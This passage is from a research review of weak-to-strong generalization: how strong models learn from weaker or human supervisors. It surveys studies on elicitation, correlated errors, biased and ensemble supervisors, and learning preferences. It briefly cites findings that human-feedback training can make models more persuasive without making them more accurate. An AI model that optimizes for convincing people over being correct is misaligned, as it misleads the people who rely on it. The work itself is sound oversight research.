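- If the cost drops to 0.2 after the first 10 labels, the EDL is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ bits.
- If the cost falls steadily over all 1,000, the average excess is 0.4 bits and the EDL is about 400 bits.

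The two models have matching scores both before and after training, but in the 8-bit case the labels mostly brought out an ability the model already had. Purely random labels give an EDL near zero because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new questions.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was often enough to achieve much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

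A small number of bits can still be essential. The rule in the poem task is simple to state, but the model was guessing without it. If EDL were applied to weak-to-strong training, it would count learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes as useful, because this helps the student predict weak labels, unless researchers measured the final loss on correct labels.

### Only the difference between two weak models

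Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether a student can learn from weak replies without imitating them. They gave it pairs of replies, one from a small model and one from an even smaller model, and trained it to make the first more likely relative to the second. The only label was which model was bigger. GPT-4o's judgments of the replies matched this label 80.5% of the time.

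The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

| Preference pairs | Model that wrote the preferred replies | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, from much larger models | | 63.0 |

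In the second row, the student improved by 2 points using preferred replies from a model 11 points worse than itself. Imitation seems unable to explain this gain. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning directly on weak models' preferred replies lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

However, the averages are also compatible with complementary knowledge. Qwen 3B was about as good as the student overall but far better at competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2), where the student rose to 42.6. The student could have learned some mathematics from those replies. Following precise instructions is better evidence for latent ability, because the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen 3B scored only 64.0.

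A more tightly controlled experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own replies to those of a 3B model from the same family, so the preferred replies contained nothing the student didn't already produce. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the score fell to 63.2 instead. The direction of the comparison mattered, but the gain was small.

In a toy task, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer replies with three bold headings to replies with two taught it to use more headings, but not how many to use. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per reply to 81, and nearly every word became a heading.

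Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its overlap with the correct direction. Suppose the student's overlap is 0.8, the better teacher's is 0.5 and the worse teacher's is 0.3. Copying either teacher would make the student worse. But subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's gives a vector with a component of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ along the correct direction, so moving the student slightly along that vector helps. If all the models' errors are unrelated, a step of 0.05 raises the student's overlap from 0.800 to 0.802, but a step of 0.2 lowers it to 0.790 because the teachers' errors then outweigh the gain.

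In this theorem, the student is more accurate than either teacher, but it still improves because comparing the two gives it information about the correct direction. The improvement comes neither from the student's latent ability nor from knowledge it could copy from one supervisor.

### Teachers that are all correct

Supervisors' answers can also differ in ways unrelated to correctness. To isolate these differences, *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* kept only the mathematics questions that all nine of its teachers had answered correctly. It then trained three Qwen2.5 students on each teacher's written solutions. Teachers with higher test accuracy did not consistently produce better students. Since every final answer was correct, the differences between students can't come from some teachers knowing answers that others didn't.

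Such differences can be large. In the paper's main experiment, which compared rules for choosing among correct solutions, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 82.8% on GSM8K when trained on the solutions that the best rule picked and 18.9% when trained on those that another rule picked. Geng and colleagues measured what seems to be the same model at 77.7% before any such training. Their test conditions may have differed, but the comparison suggests that the best rule's solutions added about 5 points to an ability the student already had, while the other rule's solutions lowered its score by about 59 points.

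In the other experiments in this section, too, a student may do worse with a different supervisor because of the form of the answers rather than their content. But holding correctness fixed also removes the questions on which a teacher's unique knowledge would show, so this experiment shows that something besides knowledge matters without ruling out that knowledge matters too.

### Feedback in place of labels

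*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) compares the contributions of student and teacher without any training. A student model attempts a problem, a teacher model comments on each wrong attempt, and the student tries again, for up to ten attempts. The researchers used 13 models of 1 to 120 billion parameters in both roles, for a total of 169 pairs, and calculated how much of the variation in improvement each role accounts for.

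| Problems | Due to the student | Due to the teacher | Best teacher minus worst, same student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 86% | 9% | 16 points |
| Competitive programming | 83% | 10% | 16 points |
| Language puzzles | 80% | 13% | 12 points |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 96% | 1% | 9 points |

The student's share is large partly because retrying helps even without feedback. On the mathematics problems, students improved by an average of 21 points from retrying alone and 37 points with each student's best teacher. The last column shows that the choice of teacher still matters a good deal when the student is fixed, as in weak-to-strong training.

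In many of the pairs, the teacher was weaker at the task than the student. For example, Gemma4-31B solved about 42% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt and Qwen3.5-9B solved about 10%, yet Qwen was Gemma's best teacher. Gemma reached 72.9% with Qwen's feedback, 71.5% with its own and 66.0% with none. The 1.4-point difference between Qwen's feedback and Gemma's own could easily be luck, because it is about 7 problems out of 512 and Qwen was the best of 13 teachers.

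### What the AI agents' methods relied on

The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* could combine weak labels with the student's own structure however they chose. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods for the chat-preference data, where the best earlier method had a PGR of 0.23.

| Method | PGR | Use of the weak labels | Use of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe with evolution | 0.93 | Decide which end of the probe means "better", weight the examples, start the training | A probe fitted without labels, then a search for answers that stay consistent when the two replies swap places |
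| Corrected labels | 0.78 | Noisy evidence about the true label | Its own preferences under several prompts, combined with that evidence |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train on half of them | Pick the half that best fits its representation |
| Confident labels first | 0.68 | Train on the most confident half, then on all | Nothing beyond ordinary training |
| Learnability | 0.62 | Train on labels refined by the student | Soften the labels it learns least from |

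All five methods used the weak labels, and the two with the highest scores relied most on the student. In the first of these, the labels did little more than give the student an initial direction before a long stage without labels. This fits the latent-ability explanation, but a method that hardly used the student's structure still reached 0.68, so a high score doesn't require heavy use of it. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so information from the correct labels influenced which methods they kept.

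Results on other data are more informative. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method, which relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those predictions were much poorer. When the researchers tried the corrected-labels method on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise, because the pretrained model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that better prompting would have elicited clearer preferences. Methods that rely on the student's ability therefore stop working when that ability is missing or hard to elicit.

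### Facts that only the supervisor knows

None of these experiments used a task where the supervisor was known to have facts the student lacked. Most covered ordinary science, mathematics and reading comprehension, where a large model has probably read more than its supervisor, so it is not surprising that students needed little from their supervisors. The poem task comes closest to an exception, but the researchers tried it only without labels, so it doesn't show how much a weak supervisor could have taught the student.

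Researchers could create the missing case, in which only the supervisor has the relevant facts, by inventing those facts. They could train a small model on descriptions of several hundred imaginary animal species, including which are venomous, and have it label questions about them for a large student model that has not seen the descriptions. They would then test the student on new questions that depend on the same facts, such as whether a hiker bitten by one of these animals needs an antidote. A control supervisor could give labels that are equally accurate overall but contain errors about the invented species and fewer errors elsewhere. If the student answers the new questions better when trained on the first supervisor's labels, those labels have passed on the supervisor's knowledge. If it only memorizes the training questions, labels are a poor way to pass on facts, even those that only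 the supervisor has.

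## What follows for supervision by weaker AI and by people

How best to train a system more capable than its supervisor depends on which explanation of weak-to-strong gains is correct. If weak labels mainly bring out latent ability, the labels have to make the task clear, but many of them can be wrong. If the student needs the supervisor's own knowledge, the supervisor should have knowledge the student lacks. If the student filters out the supervisor's errors, the result depends on which errors the student can copy, and a more accurate supervisor isn't always better. Most experiments can't tell these explanations apart, so it seems wise to plan for how supervision could fail under each one.

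### Learning to predict what people say

Even when labels only have to identify the task, a student can learn the wrong one from them. Suppose people label claims as true or false, and most of them believe the myth that we use only a tenth of our brains. A student that learned to predict their labels would repeat the myth even if it could recognize it as false. Burns and colleagues call this imitating the supervisor, and they draw the concern from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues (2022) on models that simulate a human instead of giving their own best answer.

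The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did imitate their supervisors to some extent. Plain fine-tuning consistently produced high agreement between student and supervisor, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, at least 10 points of that agreement must be on the supervisor's mistakes. On the reward-model data, students much larger than their supervisors often started getting worse before they had seen every training example once. They can't have been memorizing repeated examples, so they were probably learning a pattern in the errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, which takes correct labels to find, would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

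Encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. They also varied the type of error and found that students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. Human errors may be among the easiest to imitate, since large models learn to predict human writing, so larger students could copy more errors than smaller ones when people do the labelling.

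Canavan and colleagues later tested how adding irrelevant features to mathematics problems affects accuracy. The most distracting feature was a professor's stated opinion about the answer, which lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results bear only indirectly on weak supervision, because the researchers didn't test fine-tuning on weak labels and the professor's opinion was in the prompt rather than in the labels.

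Training on human judgments can also fail in a related way. Canavan and colleagues cite Wen, Zhong and others (2025), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that pretrained models are robust to artificial label noise but not to human errors. Human errors depend on the text being labelled, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

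A supervisor could avoid giving the student any answers to imitate. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using the weak model as a critic, which only has to suggest a direction for revision that doesn't mislead the strong model. This is much easier than providing a correct label. But a critic who believes the myth about brains would still mislead the student, perhaps more persuasively than a bare label would.

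### Mistakes that models share with people

The imitation problem assumes that the student knows better than its supervisor. Sometimes it doesn't, because it has the same misconception.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined which wrong answers models chose on multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would match the students' most common wrong answer 33% of the time. When the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was wrong, it picked that answer 51.6% of the time. The largest, with 72 billion, did so 59.3% of the time. So models share many of the students' misconceptions, and the largest model's mistakes were no less like the students' than the smallest model's were.

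The reasoning errors of people and models also overlap. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems. People and models both answered correctly when the soup in a problem got warmer, but both did badly when the soup was on a table and the answer was "colder". *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors on 56 tasks that people and models had each got wrong at least once. The errors fell into similar categories, although order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models.

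None of these studies trained a model on human labels, but they suggest that human supervision will leave some errors in place whichever explanation is right. Elicitation can't bring out an answer that the student doesn't have, and filtering is unlikely to remove a mistake that the student is prone to make.

### Whether other AI systems are different enough

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI supervisors chosen from different developers would make different mistakes from the student. They used 130 language models from a public leaderboard and two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's similarity (CAPA) with the others in its group. They left out models from the same developer because these might share training data or descend from one another.

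More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held within individual subjects as well as overall, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study only observed existing models, so it can't establish the cause. It also compares CAPA between groups of very different accuracy, where the measure is least reliable.

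Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. By their regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 74% of the time. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, having the same developer or the same architecture each added about 7 points to agreement, but accurate models agreed more even after allowing for this. Models from different developers can still make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced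 a connection.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. Accurate models have few errors left, and a larger share of those will come from questions where the answer key is wrong. If two good models both give the right answer to such a question, the study counts it as a shared mistake.

For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The difference matters a lot for averaging. If $k$ forecasters are equally accurate, have no overall bias and have an error correlation of $r$, the squared error of their average is

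$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

times that of one forecaster. Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 cuts the squared error by 53%, but with a correlation of 0.77 it cuts it by only 15%. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figure comes from other research and because a surprising event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

Shared mistakes do the most damage when a weaker model judges a stronger one. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key. If that judge is right on 70% of questions, a student that answers every question correctly would score only 70%, and a student can score higher only by making some of the same mistakes as the judge. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues saw a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B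 marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

This is a reason to look for supervisors unlike the student, but not yet to expect larger weak-to-strong gains from them, because the similarity between supervisor and student in Goel and colleagues' training experiment varied mostly by task and hardly at all from one supervisor to another.

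### Why accuracy doesn't settle a supervisor's value

If students filter out some of their supervisor's errors, choosing a supervisor requires knowing which errors the student will copy. The example from Li and Cai mentioned earlier, in which unlabelled data can't show which supervisor to choose, is simple enough to work through.

Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's representation contains $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors give the labels

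$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

Training a student on either one simply removes the $v$ term. Now suppose that the correct answer is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ (case A) or $-\tfrac12 u - v$ (case B). The inputs, labels and students are the same in both cases, but the mean squared errors are very different:

| Source of the answers | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
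| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on an equal mix of both | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student trained on the best mix | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In case A, supervisor 1 is right about $v$, and the student discards that knowledge. In case B, supervisor 1 has $v$ backwards, and removing that error helps.

The equal mix is sensible for someone who can't tell which case they are in. It does only 0.25 points worse than the best mix, and much better than either supervisor alone, because the supervisors' errors on $u$ cancel. Using the weights that are best for the other case would be a full point worse than the best mix. The table also shows why it's a mistake to choose a supervisor by the gain it produces. In case A, the student of supervisor 2 improves on its supervisor by 3 points but still ends up far worse than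 the student of supervisor 1, which does a point worse than its own supervisor.

A single correct answer would settle this example, since the two candidate truths always have opposite signs. Real problems have noisy labels and more than two candidates, but Li and Cai prove that choosing the best weights for $m$ supervisors still requires estimating at most $m-1$ numbers. Each number describes how the truth lines up with a difference between two possible students. Whether the student will beat its supervisor is a separate question that depends on the part of the labels the student failed to learn, so an experimenter may be able to answer one question and not the other.

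Agreement between supervisors is a poor substitute for correct answers. Comparing their labels shows where they differ but cannot reveal an error they all share, and such an error can change how much weight each supervisor's labels should get. If capable models increasingly share mistakes, a panel of them will look more trustworthy than it is.

Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear, so the count of $m-1$ numbers may not apply. The basic problem surely remains, because using a more complicated student doesn't make the correct answers any more visible.

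### A supervisor with a biased education

Biased supervisors can still be useful. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as photographs where nearly all cows stand in pastures and nearly all camels in deserts. The unusual photographs, such as a cow in a desert, are the minority group. The outcome depends on this group's share of the supervisor's training data ($\eta_\ell$), the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student ($\eta_u$), and the test data ($\eta_t$).

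The simplest version of the theory has plenty of weak labels, a supervisor that describes the background with one number, and a student whose representation of backgrounds is unrelated to the supervisor's. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } 2 + M(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

where $M$ measures how sharply the supervisor's representation separates usual from unusual backgrounds. Take $M = 20$, a supervisor whose training data had 40% unusual photographs, and a test set with 50%. The supervisor's error is 2.2. If the unlabelled data also has 40%, the student's error is 1.0. If it has only 10%, the student's error is 2.8 and the student is worse than its supervisor, no matter how many labels it gets.

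A fitted model is most reliable around the average of its training data, so the supervisor's background-related errors tend to cancel when the student trains on the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor did. With a different mix, they leave a consistent error, which the student learns.

Experiments with image classifiers on four datasets fit the theory. When supervisors had learned from balanced data, students gained more from unlabelled data that was also balanced. When supervisors had learned from very unbalanced data, students still beat them on all four datasets if the unlabelled data was equally unbalanced. But the gain shrank as the researchers balanced the unlabelled data by adding more of the minority group, which is the usual remedy for this kind of bias.

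The researchers' remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalizes it less for contradicting a label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Part of the benefit seems to come from bringing the group balance of the student's training data closer to that of the supervisor's. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the unlabelled data was balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group.

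Like Dong and colleagues' formula, this one doesn't cover a supervisor who can't see the relevant difference at all. It does suggest checking whether the cases a human supervisor is about to label resemble the ones they learned from, for example when the supervisor is a doctor who has mostly treated one group of patients.

### Several supervisors

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses several weak supervisors to compensate for the unreliability of any one. It trains up to five weak models in sequence, with each new model concentrating on the words in the answers that earlier ones got wrong. The models then write labels together by a weighted vote on each word. In the main experiment, the supervisors were copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student had 7 billion parameters. Unlike most weak-to-strong students, this one also trained on the correct labels that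 the supervisors had learned from, which makes it possible to see what the weak labels added.

| Questions | Correct labels only | Plus one supervisor's labels | Plus the group's labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Cause and effect (Quartz) | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Mathematics | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Hard school science | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
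| Hard cause and effect | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Hard mathematics | 49.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

In the last three rows, the correct labels covered only easy questions. One supervisor's labels added less than 2 points except on hard mathematics. The group's labels added 1 to 4 points more, which brought the student close to its ceiling in most rows.

The improvement came mostly from better labels. The group was 1 to 4 points more accurate than a single supervisor, and on five of the six tests the student's gain over its supervisor was smaller with the group than with one model. So the experiment is good evidence for improving the supervisor before training the student. It is weaker evidence about combining different kinds of knowledge, because every member of the group started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labelled questions. A group drawn from several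 model families, or from people with different expertise, would test that better.

### Facts and preferences

Most of the tasks so far have an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. If a student overrules its supervisor about which planet is largest and is right, nothing is lost. But the answer to a question about what people want does depend on who is asking. If a supervisor asks for a short reply and the student writes a long one because it has learned that long replies are better, the student hasn't corrected an error, because the supervisor was the authority on the question.

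When the task is to learn the supervisor's own preferences, the supervisor has complementary knowledge almost by definition, however weak they are at everything else. In the poem task of Wen and colleagues, for example, even great skill at judging poetry would not reveal that a particular reader likes poems about the sun. Filtering can also do harm. If a tenth of the labellers want something different from the rest, their labels look just like scattered errors, and training that removes errors would remove their preferences too.

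One argument is that pretrained models have already learned a great deal about what people want, because people write about it constantly. If so, preferences are one more latent ability, and a few labels should be enough to specify whose preferences count. The best evidence for this view is the trial in which an assistant trained on a Claude model's own labels matched one trained on human labels. But a reward model did the scoring, and a high score from it may not mean that users would be satisfied. The reward-model results of Burns and colleagues are evidence against the view, since students there recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. That could mean that preferences are hard to elicit, or that the students hadn't learned them.

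A study of emotion labels suggests that the supervisor's knowledge and the student's ability both matter. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) gave models a text with its human label and asked them to copy the label. When a model gave a different label, the human one was often unreasonable, and with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, people tended to prefer the replacement. But people did not prefer the labels that models predicted without seeing the human one, which suggests that the models could help find careless annotations but not replace the annotators. If this holds more widely, it would be sensible to let the student question human preference labels and have a person settle the disagreements.

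Elicitation methods would be more useful if they at least indicated which questions are matters of opinion, but those tested by Canavan and colleagues did not. Some were good at ranking correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones, but their scores for political value judgements were spread almost as widely as their scores for mathematics. A user would see confident verdicts on both gun rights and a sum, with nothing to show that the first is a matter of opinion.

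### From small models to human supervisors

Much of the evidence about where gains come from involves supervisors with at most a few billion parameters, students with fewer than 10 billion, and questions with two possible answers. The algebra of gains applies equally to human supervisors, and the theorems carry over wherever their assumptions hold, but the measured effect sizes probably don't carry over.

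Two-option questions are a special case because rejecting a wrong answer is the same as giving the right one, so a student that merely doubts its supervisor will correct some errors. If a person approves a flawed 40-page report, doubting their verdict doesn't produce a sound report. Weak labels often damaged the already trained students that Somerstep and colleagues studied, and current systems also resemble those students more than ones that had only been pretrained.

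The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of tests with human supervisors. Agrawal and colleagues concede that work of this kind can't test a real person supervising a superhuman model. Experiments can still have real people supervise models that exceed them on a particular task, and a few come close to doing so. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues are probably the clearest case so far of a gain over human supervisors, but they could average over many players' moves and had no latent ability from pretraining to elicit. The blog-post experiment of Wen and colleagues used too few human labels to settle much.

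Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models. A version with adults would be easy to run. People without medical training could label several thousand medical claims, and a small model could label the same claims, with its number of errors adjusted to match theirs. Two copies of a strong model would then be trained, one on each set of labels. If the copy trained on human labels repeats more of its supervisor's errors on new claims, human errors are easier to imitate, and the published gains overstate what human supervision would achieve. If the two copies do equally well, small models are a better stand-in for people than Burns and colleagues feared.
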